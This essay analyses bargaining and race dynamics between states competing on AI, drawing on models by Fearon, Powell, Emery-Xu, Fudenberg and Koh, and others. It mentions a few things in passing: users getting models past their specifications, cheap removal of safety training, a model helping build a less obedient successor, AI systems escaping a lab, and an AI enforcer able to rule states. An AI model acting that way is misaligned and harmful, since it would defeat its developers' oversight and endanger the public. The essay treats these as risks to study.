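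They also consider having developers build restraint into an AI by writing respect for sovereignty into its model specification, the document that describes how it should behave. This would signal restraint but not guarantee it. Users often get models to do things their developers forbid, and anyone who holds a model's parameters can cheaply undo some kinds of safety training. Even a model that obeyed its specification might help build a less obedient successor, or do harmless-looking research that leads to a weapon. B would also need proof that A had no other powerful system, which is the hardest kind of claim to verify.

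### Deals that enforce themselves

A good negotiator can sometimes do without a promise by arranging a deal that each side will want to keep at every stage. The simplest way is to slow the power shift. Add a third period to the first example, and let A's chance of winning start at 0.7 and end at 0.2. War at the outset is now worth 2.1 − 0.2 = 1.9 to A. Whether A fights depends on how far its chance has fallen by the second period:

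| A's chance of winning in each period | Most A can get from lasting peace | What A does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.2 | fights at once |
| 0.7, 0.5, 0.2 | 1.8 | fights at once |
| 0.7, 0.58, 0.2 | 1.96 | keeps the peace |
| 0.7, 0.65, 0.2 | 2.0 | fights by the second period |

In the third row, A would get 1.16 − 0.2 = 0.96 by fighting in the second period, so B gives it that much to avoid a war. If A also gets the whole of the first prize, its total can reach 1.96. In the last row, the decline starts too slowly. A would get 1.1 by fighting in the second period, but B can give it at most 1, so it cannot prevent a war. The pace of the decline therefore has to work at every stage, and an AI delegate could help by testing thousands of schedules and rejecting any that one side would want to abandon halfway.

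B might still cheat by rushing ahead in secret. If B gives A no more than it has to, keeping to the schedule in the third row brings B 1.1 in total. Rushing ahead brings B 1.86 if A does not notice, and 0.7 if A notices in time and fights. B will therefore keep to the schedule only if A would catch it at least about two times in three. Even if neither side cheats, an unexpected breakthrough could ruin the schedule by turning the situation in the third row into the one in the first.

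Small steps also matter when the concessions themselves confer power. Powell's example is the Golan Heights. Advanced AI chips are similar, since a country that receives them is in a stronger position the next time it bargains. In a 1996 model, Fearon found that such concessions need not cause war if small ones bring only small changes in power. The danger comes when one more concession makes a state's power jump, for example by giving it control of a mountain pass. Powell showed that if war destroys a fixed share of the benefits, only a large jump in power makes war certain. If that share is a fifth, the jump must be at least 25 percentage points. Negotiators could trade chips in small batches, but they might not know which batch would make the rival's power jump.

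*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) proposes a different exchange, in which the laggard stops its research and the leader shares some of what it knows. In the model, research produces discoveries at random and sometimes causes accidents that harm both states. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it passes on an older one, so the gap between the two states stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard resumes research, the race begins again.

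The deal holds because the laggard keeps the ability to race. Cash payments can fail because they don't preserve that threat. As the leader pulls further ahead, it has less to fear from the laggard and will eventually stop paying. The laggard expects this and resumes racing while it still has a chance, so the leader may never start paying. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough that the leader still has a reason to satisfy it.

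Whether the bargain works often depends on how far ahead the leader is. In one of Stafford and Trager's calculations, it works when the leader is two discoveries ahead, but not one or three. With a lead of one, the laggard would rather try to overtake, and with a lead of three, the leader is confident enough to keep its discoveries to itself. Raising the stakes can help, because a leader that fears losing will share even with a more distant rival. When they reduced the harm of losing the race from 4 to 1, the leader preferred not to share at any gap, so there was no deal.

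*The IAEA Solution* also reports that such bargains do not require perfect monitoring. For some parameter values, the deal holds even if the laggard can do research in secret, because the cost and accident risk outweigh its small chance of winning. In another version, the laggard cannot see what the leader has discovered, so it expects the leader to share a piece of knowledge on a fixed schedule. That deal is more fragile, because an unlucky leader may have nothing left to share and will appear to be cheating.

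The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully and checks that they are not building weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union first wanted a treaty that only stopped the spread of nuclear weapons. Other countries objected, and the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty also promised them help with civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries have had the ability to build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so. Security guarantees also contributed to this restraint, and some studies found that countries that received civilian help were more likely to seek weapons.

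The bargain has a serious limit when applied to AI. The laggard lets the leader reach the most powerful technology first, and the model does not cover what happens next. It also allows the laggard to respond by racing but not by going to war. If the laggard believed that the leader would use the technology to threaten its survival, a steady supply of older discoveries would be poor compensation. An AI delegate could work out which discoveries to share and when, but it could not make the leader behave well after winning.

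Eric Drexler's essay *Coercive Cooperation* proposes removing the chance of conquest that tempts a state to break its word. Rivals would use AI to design and build defences so strong that neither could conquer the other, and each would check that the other's forces were suited only to defence. They could do much of this work in factories and laboratories built for the arms race. A state that saw the opportunity first would press the other to join, mainly by pointing out the dangers of an unrestrained race rather than by threatening punishment.

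Drexler illustrates the choice with a payoff of 95 for each side if both choose defence. If one side dominates, it gets 100 and the other loses 100. A state that was sure its rival had chosen defence would therefore still gain 5 by seeking dominance. If a failed attempt led back to a race worth 0 on average, inspectors could remove this incentive by catching only 5% of attempts in time to stop them. If dominance were worth 200, they would need to catch 53%. Drexler admits that the small difference between 95 and 100 reflects material welfare and may undervalue the satisfaction of crushing an enemy or recovering sacred land.

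The essay does not describe such weapons in detail, and Patell and Guest show why they would be hard to build. A weapon that fires only after an enemy attack needs a way to detect the attack. Its owner might fake an attack to unlock it, and the enemy might disguise a real one to keep it locked. A missile that switches itself off over the rival's territory is simpler, because it only needs to track its own position. These limits would reassure the rival only if they covered most of the arsenal and the owner could not secretly build unrestricted weapons.

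### Deals that need an enforcer

If a deal will leave one side free to break it, that side needs to face some outside penalty for doing so. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a foreign country and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy them if Washington broke its promise. This kind of penalty can work in their model, but chips that seem valuable today might be trivial to a country with superintelligence. Such a country might also take the chips back by force, although it would have to do so at the same moment as it attacked its rival.

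A penalty could also take effect automatically. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, any party could report a serious breach to the UN Security Council, and sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. An AI version might cut the power to a country's military data centres if sensors detected that it had launched a first strike. A false alarm could leave the country defenceless, and its rival would have a strong incentive to cause one. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such arrangements today.

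AI systems might eventually enforce agreements between rival states. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (revised July 2026) suggests that advanced AIs might be able to make credible commitments that humans cannot, including in diplomacy between national AI projects. In the most ambitious version, rival states would hand their weapons to AI systems with fixed rules, which would punish any state that broke the settlement. The American states did something similar when they gave a federal government power over themselves, but rival great powers have never trusted an institution that much.

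An enforcer does not always need to be reliable. In the two-period example, A needed 0.2 more than B could credibly pay. If an enforcer had an even chance of making B pay, a promise of slightly more than 0.4 would be enough. But suppose A would also lose its independence, which it values at 5, if the enforcer failed. Then, even if B promised half of the second prize, the enforcer would have to work about 95% of the time.

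It is unclear how anyone could establish such reliability. Inspecting a model's parameters does not show how it will behave, and one side could secretly sabotage a jointly trained system. Supporters can reply that more capable AIs would be better at checking one another, and that leaders whose armies already ran on AI would find the step less strange. States could also start with small agreements and extend them. Rival states have not yet tried any of this, and AI may be able to win wars before it can strike deals. As the stakes rose, a government that feared losing might attack during the talks.

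Even if AI enforcement worked, it would be dangerous, because an enforcer strong enough to restrain a superpower could also rule one. That enforcer might never wear out or face a challenger. The settlement would reflect who held power when the states signed it. If the AIs served leaders rather than their countries, a few people could permanently divide the world among themselves.

The leading state would also have to hand over its weapons before its advantage was complete, because afterwards nobody could force it to. Until then, each side would need to keep enough strength to punish the other for backing out. A negotiator could divide the handover into stages, like the slow decline in the three-period example, but a sudden advance in AI could give one side a reason to stop halfway.

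## Can the stakes of an AI race be divided?

Handing over power in stages works only if each stage leaves both states with something worth keeping. Some writers doubt that an AI race can end that way. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) assumes that the first state to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do any mental task a person can, would gain military and economic dominance, and that the other would lose its sovereignty. Coming second would then be worth almost nothing. If only one state can be dominant, it is unclear what a 60:40 split would mean.

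### Side payments and lotteries

Fearon argued that when the stakes can't be divided, one side can take the whole prize and compensate the other with money or a concession in another dispute. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President William McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. In the first numerical example, war was worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B. If A takes the whole prize, worth 1, any payment to B between 0.3 and 0.5 leaves both better off than war.

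States can also take turns or draw lots. Fearon notes that Mafia bosses apparently avoided damaging internal wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts among families. Suppose A and B hold a draw that gives the whole prize to A with probability 0.6 and to B with probability 0.4. The draw is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, so each has the same chance of winning as in a war and avoids the 0.1 loss from fighting.

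Powell showed that this argument is general. In any fight over an indivisible object, however complicated, both sides would prefer a lottery with the same odds and no fighting, so a bargaining range always exists. But whoever loses the draw gets nothing by accepting the result, while going to war would give A 0.5 or B 0.3. Either loser would therefore fight, and both sides know this before they draw. Powell compares the lottery to arbitration, which saves two companies the cost of a lawsuit only if the loser cannot then go to court. He therefore classed indivisible stakes as a commitment problem, like the power shifts discussed earlier.

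Lotteries work better when each draw is for something small. A Mafia family that loses one contract can hope to win the next, and would lose more in a war than the contract was worth. The loser of a single draw for permanent control of AGI would have no second chance. It would also have to stand aside for months or years while the winner built the system, and could attack at any time before the system was finished.

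A lottery avoids the need to divide the prize, but the two sides must still agree on the odds. In the earlier case, A put its chance of winning at 0.7 and B put A's chance at 0.4, so no lottery would suit both.

### When politics makes a prize indivisible

The Franco-Prussian War of 1870 grew out of a dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne. The two candidates could have alternated as king, but Fearon supposes that nobody suggested it, because it would have broken too many conventions to be workable domestically. He concluded that when stakes seem indivisible, the cause is usually domestic politics rather than the stakes themselves.

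In *Uncommon Ground* (2006), the political scientist Stacie Goddard argued that territory becomes indivisible because of how negotiators justify their claims to it. They choose arguments that will win support, but some of these leave them unable to recognise the other side's claim as legitimate. In her main case, Ulster, she found that the battle for support over Irish self-rule made the territory indivisible, and that this could have been avoided. She also lists Taiwan among the territories that appear indivisible, according to Duck of Minerva's *Territoriality and Beyond* (2009). That matters for AI because Taiwan makes many of the world's advanced chips.

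Ron Hassner is more pessimistic about religious sites. His page *holy places* summarises work going back to 2003, in which he argues that such sites are indivisible because of what believers experience as sacred. He thinks rival groups can share only the holy places that matter least, which are small folk sites. But he also describes successful compromises in Jerusalem in 1967 and Mecca in 1979.

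In *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible*, the anthropologist Richard Sosis accepts that a shrine is usually indivisible but thinks sacred land is different. People revere an idea of the land that may bear little resemblance to the ground itself, so negotiators can sometimes divide the ground and leave the idea intact. Sosis points out that Israeli governments proclaimed from 1972 that Gaza was eternally united with Israel, yet Israel dismantled its settlements there in 2005. He also quotes the political scientist Monica Toft's warning that an indivisibility people have constructed may be as hard to remove as a natural one.

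Powell answers all these writers that a lottery would still be better than fighting, even over a holy place. This is true if both sides care only about their chances of getting it. But a believer who thinks gambling for a shrine is sacrilege would reject the lottery itself, and Powell's calculation leaves that out.

Sovereignty, status and ideology could each make the stakes of an AI race hard to divide. No government wants only part of its independence, but two states can both be independent as long as neither gains a decisive strategic advantage. A deal should therefore protect both states' sovereignty rather than split it. Status is harder to share, since only one country can be first. Ideology could make compromise shameful. If leaders tell their citizens that the race will decide whether democracy or Communist rule prevails, they will struggle to defend a deal that guarantees the rival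 a third of the world's computing power.

Trump's statement that beating China is the main thing that matters suggests that the stakes can't be divided. But neither government treats AI that way yet. They have agreed to talk about its dangers, and Washington restricts China's access to chips by degrees.

### Income, security, control and prestige

Some of the stakes in an AI race are much easier to share than others, and income is the easiest. A windfall clause, which researchers proposed in 2020, would commit the winner to hand over part of its profits from AI. Tan calculates how large that share would have to be to stop two states from rushing.

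Suppose an AGI costs 1 to build and has a 0.8 chance of working safely, while a failure would do 10 worth of harm to each state. Building it benefits the two states together only if a safe AGI would be worth more than 6.25. But if the winner keeps all of that value, each state would rather build the AGI than let its rival do so once the value exceeds 1.25. The harm from failure doesn't affect this choice, because each state suffers it whichever one builds the AGI. Giving the runner-up 40% of the value raises this threshold to 6.25, so neither state has a reason to rush to build an AGI before it is worthwhile for both together. Even if a failure would do 100 worth of harm to each state, the runner-up would need only 49% to remove the incentive to rush.

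Tan's comparison assumes that if one state waits, the other will go ahead, and that both are equally careful. If each believes that it has a 0.8 chance of building AGI safely and that its rival has only a 0.7 chance, Tan's formulas imply that both would still want to go first under an equal split, however much AGI was worth. Each would be racing to stop a rival it considers less careful from building AGI first, and sharing the profits would not make that rival more careful.

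It is also unclear who would make the winner pay. Tan presents the windfall clause as a treaty that takes effect after someone succeeds, but a state that had ended its rival's sovereignty could ignore the treaty. The clause is more promising if the prize is mainly commercial and the winner still needs customers and allies.

Making less depend on who comes first can slow an AI race without ending it. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled three competing AI companies and varied the share of their potential gains that depended on coming first. When that share was half, the companies put 50% of their computing power into making AI more capable, and the chance of catastrophe was 75%. When it was a quarter, they put in about 8%, and the chance fell to 49%. A shared limit on research cut the risk to about 6% in the model. The model's inputs are illustrative,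 and the 75% comes from another group's scenario.

Most proposals for sharing AI's benefits are aimed at poorer countries. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis describe three approaches: sharing resources, access and profits. In *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) worry that AI development could leave out billions of people. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) presents such sharing as a way to persuade states that are not at the forefront of AI to sign a treaty. China is at or near the forefront, so it would presumably want more than access to American products.

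Security is the hardest stake to replace with money, because a government that fears for its survival will not accept payment instead. A deal can offer restraint on both sides, but the state that is ahead may expect to do better without one. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which examines chips that could help enforce a treaty, finds that even a state with an 80% chance of winning the race might join an equal agreement if it feared catastrophe enough and did not value victory too highly. Otherwise, the state that is behind could offer concessions to persuade it to join.

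For example, suppose racing carries a 0.2 chance of an accident that destroys the prize, and the leader has a 0.8 chance of winning if there is no accident. The leader then expects 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the prize from racing and would refuse an equal split. The laggard expects only 0.16, so it would concede up to 0.84. A deal that gave the leader 0.7 would leave both better off than racing, although the laggard's public might find the terms humiliating.

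States could share control over the technology by building it together. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a joint project under an international treaty. The project would give states that might otherwise be sidelined a say in how AI develops and a share of the benefits. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a looser "Frontier AI Collaborative" that could give states legitimate access to powerful systems. More speculatively, it suggests that this could reduce instability between competing countries.

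Joint projects have to keep dangerous knowledge from spreading while letting in people from many countries. The MAGIC proposal would screen recruits for security risks and conflicts of interest. This would be very difficult between the United States and China, because the best-qualified researchers on each side could take what they learned back to a national programme.

Publishing everything would be another way to share control. In Gan's model, if every company released all its findings immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Gan notes that in practice companies publish late and leave things out. Rival states would have even more reason than companies to withhold their best work.

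The three approaches that Clare and colleagues describe leave out prestige, though it may be easy to share. Two governments could announce a discovery together or give a joint laboratory two directors. In 1975 an American and a Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit and both countries took credit, but the Americans had already won the race to the Moon. Ambiguity can also help. Washington and Beijing gave their new dialogue different names, so each could present it to its own public in the terms it preferred.

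### An AI with two owners

If two states built an AI system together, they would have to decide whose wishes it should serve. John Harsanyi showed that when the owners share the same beliefs, the system should give each owner's interests a fixed weight and maximise the weighted total. The resulting policy is efficient, meaning no other policy would be better for one owner without being worse for the other. Critch and Russell (2017) proved in *Servant of Many Masters* that fixed weights are not enough for efficiency when the owners' beliefs differ.

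Their example is a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0, whatever its colour. Nobody has seen the cake yet, but Alice is 90% sure that it is red and Bob is 90% sure that it is green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this second policy.

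Under the theorem, an efficient system starts with a weight for each owner and multiplies it by the probability the owner assigned to what the system has since observed. Influence therefore shifts towards the owner whose predictions prove right. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, Alice ends up with 90% of the weight. Giving her the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, while cutting it in half scores only 20. If each had been only 60% sure of the colour, the whole cake would score 0.6 × 30 = 18 and the robot would cut it in half, so the bet is worth making only when the owners disagree strongly.

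Suppose A and B own an AI system jointly, with equal weights. A thinks each year has an 80% chance of fast AI progress, and B thinks the chance is 20%. After one fast year, A has 80% of the weight. After two, it has 94%, and after three, more than 98%.

Before the system starts running, this arrangement suits both states because each expects its influence to grow. Critch and Russell hoped that such designs would make nations more willing to share one powerful system instead of racing to build two. After three fast years, however, B has less than 2% of the say in a machine it helped to pay for, and it may try to seize the computers or restart its own programme. Critch and Russell acknowledge that the owners must still be willing to uphold the contract once its implicit bets are settled, which is the same difficulty the lottery faces.

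The owners could agree that neither weight will fall below, say, 30%. This would make the contract less attractive to both at the start but give whichever one lost influence a reason to stay in it. They would also need protection against inside knowledge. A state with a secret laboratory might correctly predict fast progress because it had already made a breakthrough, and it would gain influence without being any better at forecasting. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that each owner knows the other's beliefs and has already revised its own in response.

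### Searching for trades

An AI delegate could help by looking for trades across many issues at once. Suppose states A and B must decide where to put a joint laboratory and which of them will appoint its director. Neither choice can be split. A puts 0.7 of the total value on the location and 0.3 on the director, while B's values are the other way round. Tossing a coin for each choice would give both states an expected value of 0.5, but if A chooses the location and B appoints the director, both get 0.7.

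People can find that trade easily. But 20 such yes-or-no issues can be combined in more than a million ways, and negotiators who settle them one at a time will probably miss some of the best packages. An AI delegate could compare all the combinations, including chip exports, tariffs, inspections and shares of future profits. Only experiments can show how often AI finds trades that people overlook. The delegate would also need to know what each side values besides money. Sosis cites research finding that symbolic concessions such as apologies matter significantly in conflicts over sacred values, even when they have little economic value.

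Linking issues creates its own difficulties. A package that trades tariffs for limits on AI needs the support of the trade ministry as well as the security services, and any of them might block it. The delegate also cannot find good trades without information about what both sides want. Fearon cites James Morrow's argument that private information accounts for many failures to link disputes. A government that offers lower tariffs in return for a slower AI race reveals how much it wants the race to slow down, and its rival may respond by asking for more.

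## Do clearer estimates of relative power ease a race or sharpen it?

Good AI analysts might eventually tell Washington and Beijing roughly how far one is ahead of the other. Rivals that agree on their relative strength usually find it easier to settle on terms. But until the two sides reach a deal, they are still racing, and what they learn about each other affects how carefully they race. A state that learns it is far ahead can spend months on testing without losing its lead, but it may skip the tests if it learns its rival is close behind.

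### Two racers in full view of each other

Much of this work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its performance is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest performance wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise, there is a disaster that harms everyone. The abstract reports, as a surprising result, that the danger increases the more the teams know about each other's capabilities.

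Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, studied a more general version with two states. It has four main variables:

- x, a state's capability, which varies at random between 0 and a maximum, μ
- s, its safety level, which is also the chance that its AI works if it wins
- η, enmity, or how much a state minds losing: winning safely is worth 1, a disaster 0, and a safe win by the rival 1 − η
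- m, decisiveness, or how reliably the state with the better performance (x − s) wins

They compared three situations: neither state knows even its own capability, each knows only its own, or both capabilities are public.

Suppose enmity is 0.9, so a safe win by the rival is worth only 0.1, and the better performer always wins. A has a capability of 1.5 and B has 1.4. If each knows only its own capability, the model sets each side's safety at its capability divided by 1.9, which gives 0.79 for A and 0.74 for B. A still performs better and wins, with a 21% chance of disaster. If both capabilities are public, A's safety is the gap between them divided by 0.9, or 0.11, and the chance of disaster rises to 89%.

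A would like to be more careful, but B would then gain by overtaking it. If A raised its safety to 0.3, B could overtake it by setting its own just below 0.2. That would be worth almost 0.2 to B, while letting A win would be worth 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. When A's safety is only 0.11, B would have to cut its own to about 0.01 to overtake, and would gain nothing.

When the gap is wide, publicity instead reduces the danger. Suppose A's capability is 1.0 and B's is 0.1. If A doesn't know how weak B is, it sets its safety at 0.53, leaving a 47% chance of disaster. If it does know, it can take every precaution and still win, so the chance of disaster falls to zero.

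Which effect is larger on average depends on how much capabilities vary. With enmity at 0.9 and the better performer certain to win, the model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Range of possible capabilities | Neither state knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 44% | 65% | 63% |
| 0 to 3 | 0% | 13% | 27% |

When capabilities can be as high as 3, most states are strong enough to be careful unless they know a rival is close. If capabilities are public, evenly matched states know they are close and become less careful. When capabilities are at most 1, even the winner is often a weak state that has cut corners, so making capabilities public does slightly more good than harm. It is safest when neither state knows any capabilities, including its own, because neither can tell whether cutting corners would help it,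 but no real government knows that little about its own AI.

### How luck changes the result

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the slightest edge in performance guarantees victory. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for luck, so a state gains less by cutting corners. If m is 5, for example, a performance lead of 0.1 gives a 62% chance of winning. Solving their equations for public capabilities, again with enmity at 0.9, gives these risks:

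| Gap in capability | Chance of disaster if any edge guarantees victory | Chance of disaster if m is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 56% |
| 0.45 | 50% | 44% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 15% |

Luck makes a close race safer, but it makes a lopsided one more dangerous because the laggard sometimes wins. In the last row, the leader's safety is 0.99 and the laggard's is 0.35, and the laggard wins about a fifth of the time.

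This explains why the two papers disagree about information. In the main simulation by Emery-Xu and colleagues, public capabilities are more dangerous than private ones only when m, the decisiveness of the race, is above about 6. Below that, secrecy is more dangerous because states keep cutting corners even when no rival is close. The result that surprised Armstrong and colleagues, that public capabilities can increase the danger, therefore holds in very decisive races but can reverse in others.

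Decisiveness may also rise during a race. In 1939 and 1940, scientists' estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates were much better, and the United States was spending heavily and working in secret. Emery-Xu and colleagues see this as a race that became more decisive as the goal became clearer. The United States had also entered the war by then, which might explain the change by itself. If Emery-Xu and colleagues are right, the same estimate of relative strength could ease a race in its early years and sharpen it near the end.

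A wide gap is less reassuring if the lagging state's work is dangerous too. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let that state's safety affect the risk of disaster, the risk rose, partly because laggards tend to be less careful. This assumption seems to fit AI better, since a system that escaped from the laggard's lab could do as much harm as one that escaped from the leader's.

Neither model allows the states to make a deal. In the close race between A at 1.5 and B at 1.4, racing when each can see the other's level is worth 0.11 to A and 0.01 to B. If B stayed out of the race and A took full precautions, A would get 1 and B would get 0.1. So the estimate that makes the race more dangerous also gives both states more to gain from an agreement.

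### Slowing down while a rival watches

Rivals might also restrain each other without a treaty, if each can see soon enough what the other is doing. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that advance at the same speed until they stop for good. A firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does, and a disaster would end both firms' profits. The paper notes that the model may also apply to the United States and China.

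If each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither races past the point where continuing alone is no longer worth the risk, because a firm that stops there can count on its rival to stop too. If the rival takes time to notice, the firm that stopped loses ground while the danger continues. In one of the paper's examples, if the unit of time is a year, disaster comes after one year of racing on average, and racing until disaster is a stable outcome only if a stop would go unnoticed for more than 15 years on average.

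That is a lenient standard, but it assumes that each firm knows the other is rational. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that fear their rival will never stop, whatever happens. Suppose that in the same example each firm sees only an 8% chance that its rival is rational:

| Average time for a firm to notice that its rival has stopped | What two rational firms do |
|---|---|
| 3 years | may stop together at once, or may race until disaster |
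| 1 year | race until disaster |
| 6 months | can gain by stopping first |

Faster news does harm at first because it makes waiting more attractive. A firm that expects to learn within a year whether its rival has stopped would rather keep going until it knows, and if both firms wait, neither stops. When news arrives even faster, a firm can gain by stopping first because a rational rival will soon follow. The 8% figure represents an extreme degree of distrust, chosen to show the effect. Still, the result suggests that a modest improvement in monitoring could undo a fragile understanding between governments that trust each other very little.

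In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), a later paper by Fudenberg and Koh, firms can slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a steady pace, and disaster becomes possible only when the most capable AI gets ahead of it. "Pacing" means advancing no faster than safety research. If the danger is low, both firms race. At intermediate levels, racing and pacing are both stable. If the danger is high enough, racing at all times is no longer stable.

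The paper also considers firms that hide their progress until they release a model. A firm can then speed up in secret and build a lead that its rival cannot erase. In an invented case, full-speed progress raises a firm's own profits at a rate of 30% a year and lowers its rival's at 25%. Both firms discount the future at 10% a year, and safety research moves half as fast as AI could. The paper's formulas then give the longest delay between building a model and revealing it at which pacing still holds:

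| Yearly chance of disaster if AI gets ahead of safety | Longest delay at which pacing holds |
|---|---|
| 2% | pacing fails at any delay |
| 3% | 6 months |
| 5% | 2.6 years |
| 10% | 8.9 years |
| 15% or more | any delay |

Secrecy does the most damage when firms think the danger is real but small. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside the laboratories could shorten the delay, though a leading state may refuse to be watched so closely. The table assumes the two firms start level, but the paper also covers unequal firms whose progress is public. In its pacing equilibrium, the firm that is behind races to catch up, and the leader may hold back in the meantime, provided AI has not got too far ahead of safety research.

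### Warnings that reveal progress

A developer can reveal its strength without meaning to. On 7 April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious flaws in widely used software. It restricted access to the model and began helping defenders fix the flaws. The head of OpenAI called this "fear-based marketing". Whatever Anthropic intended, its competitors learned that such a model existed.

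*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that finds proof of a danger and must decide whether to publish it. Publication helps defenders and confirms the danger to a rival, which makes hurrying look riskier. But dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so the rival also infers that it may be falling behind. Advanced laboratories have more to lose if the rival speeds up, so they withhold such findings more often.

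Suppose 70% of the laboratories that find such a danger are well advanced, and the rival speeds up only if it sees at least a 50% chance that the laboratory sending the warning is one of them. If the rival speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses 4 and a less advanced one loses 1. Sending a warning also brings a gain of 2.5 and a loss that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. In Ding's equilibrium, advanced laboratories send warnings 9% of the time and the others 21%, and the rival speeds up after 40% of warnings. If a subsidy doubles the gain, the number of warnings doubles too, but the rival speeds up after 80% of them. After a warning, the rival still sees exactly a 50% chance that the sender is well advanced, so an observer who studied only the content of the warnings would miss the change.

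Ding found that voluntary warnings reduce the total risk even if the sender's only reward is a smaller chance of a shared accident. Adding a confidential channel to the public one can also make the rival less likely to speed up after each public warning. If the sender's lead is too large to overcome, a warning instead makes the rival less inclined to invest.

There is little direct evidence of how real laboratories react. Ding notes that public records cannot show whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. But OpenAI reported starting a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

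### How people behave when they fall behind

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, put pairs of people in a simple race. In each round, a participant chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each Unsafe choice also raised the participant's own chance of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a one in five chance of being the last.

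The researchers had expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, but the comparison they had registered in advance, between the 60% and 90% groups, showed no significant difference. Participants' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. The findings about race position come from later, exploratory analysis of 338 participants.

The clearest pattern was imitation. A participant's odds of choosing Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just chosen it. Position mattered less consistently, so the paper's title overstates the evidence. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter in one version of the analysis, but this was barely significant, and in another version it was not significant. When a participant had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, the estimated odds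 rose slightly with a lead.

The experiment did not vary what participants knew about each other, so it cannot show what happens when a gap becomes public. Also, an Unsafe choice endangered only the person who made it, whereas an AI accident could harm both sides. But if governments imitate each other as these participants did, a state that learns its rival is cutting corners could do the same, even if neither learns anything new about who is ahead.

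### Would a faster race be a clearer one?

The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that uncertainty is a greater danger than speed. Her essay appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. She thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when governments know something powerful is coming but cannot tell how close a rival is to building it. They may assume the worst and strike early. A shorter period would give them less time to miscalculate.

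Kreps also expects AGI itself to help. Governments could use it to simulate how a rival would interpret a blockade or a round of sanctions, and their forecasts might converge even if their intentions did not. She expects governments and companies to run their own simulations, with common rules for testing them and presenting the results, rather than share a single system under the United Nations.

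Her argument requires openness as well as speed. She assumes that governments can follow each other's progress through published test results, computing power and other visible signs. She concedes that a state could lose out if it opens up while its rival stays secret, and that China might see an advantage in secrecy. She suggests adding transparency in small, verifiable steps.

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, takes nearly the opposite view in the same collection. He thinks competition is already making companies careless. By 2025 outside testers typically got only days or weeks with a model, though two years earlier some companies had held models back for many months before release. He also expects the strategic situation to change within weeks or months. If so, even an accurate estimate of relative power could be out of date before diplomats discuss it. Brundage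 wants common safety standards, and ways to verify them, in place before a crisis.

Karl Mueller of RAND adds that leaders act on what they believe about AI, true or not, so a false alarm about a rival's project could also lead to an attack. Fearon doubts that even real success would change as much as people fear, and argues in his chapter that AGI would not let a state safely invade or coerce a country with well-protected nuclear weapons. Leaders who believed him would be less afraid of coming second.

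Kreps argues persuasively that guessing is dangerous, but she ties openness to speed. Regular tests and inspections can make a slow race open, and a fast race can be secret. In the models, clearer estimates also seem most dangerous when the racers are close and a small edge is decisive, as might happen in a sprint to AGI.

### The missile gap

The Cold War is a test of what happens when an accurate estimate replaces a frightening one. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, and its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, soon boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union might have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. In 1960 John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the need to close this "missile gap".

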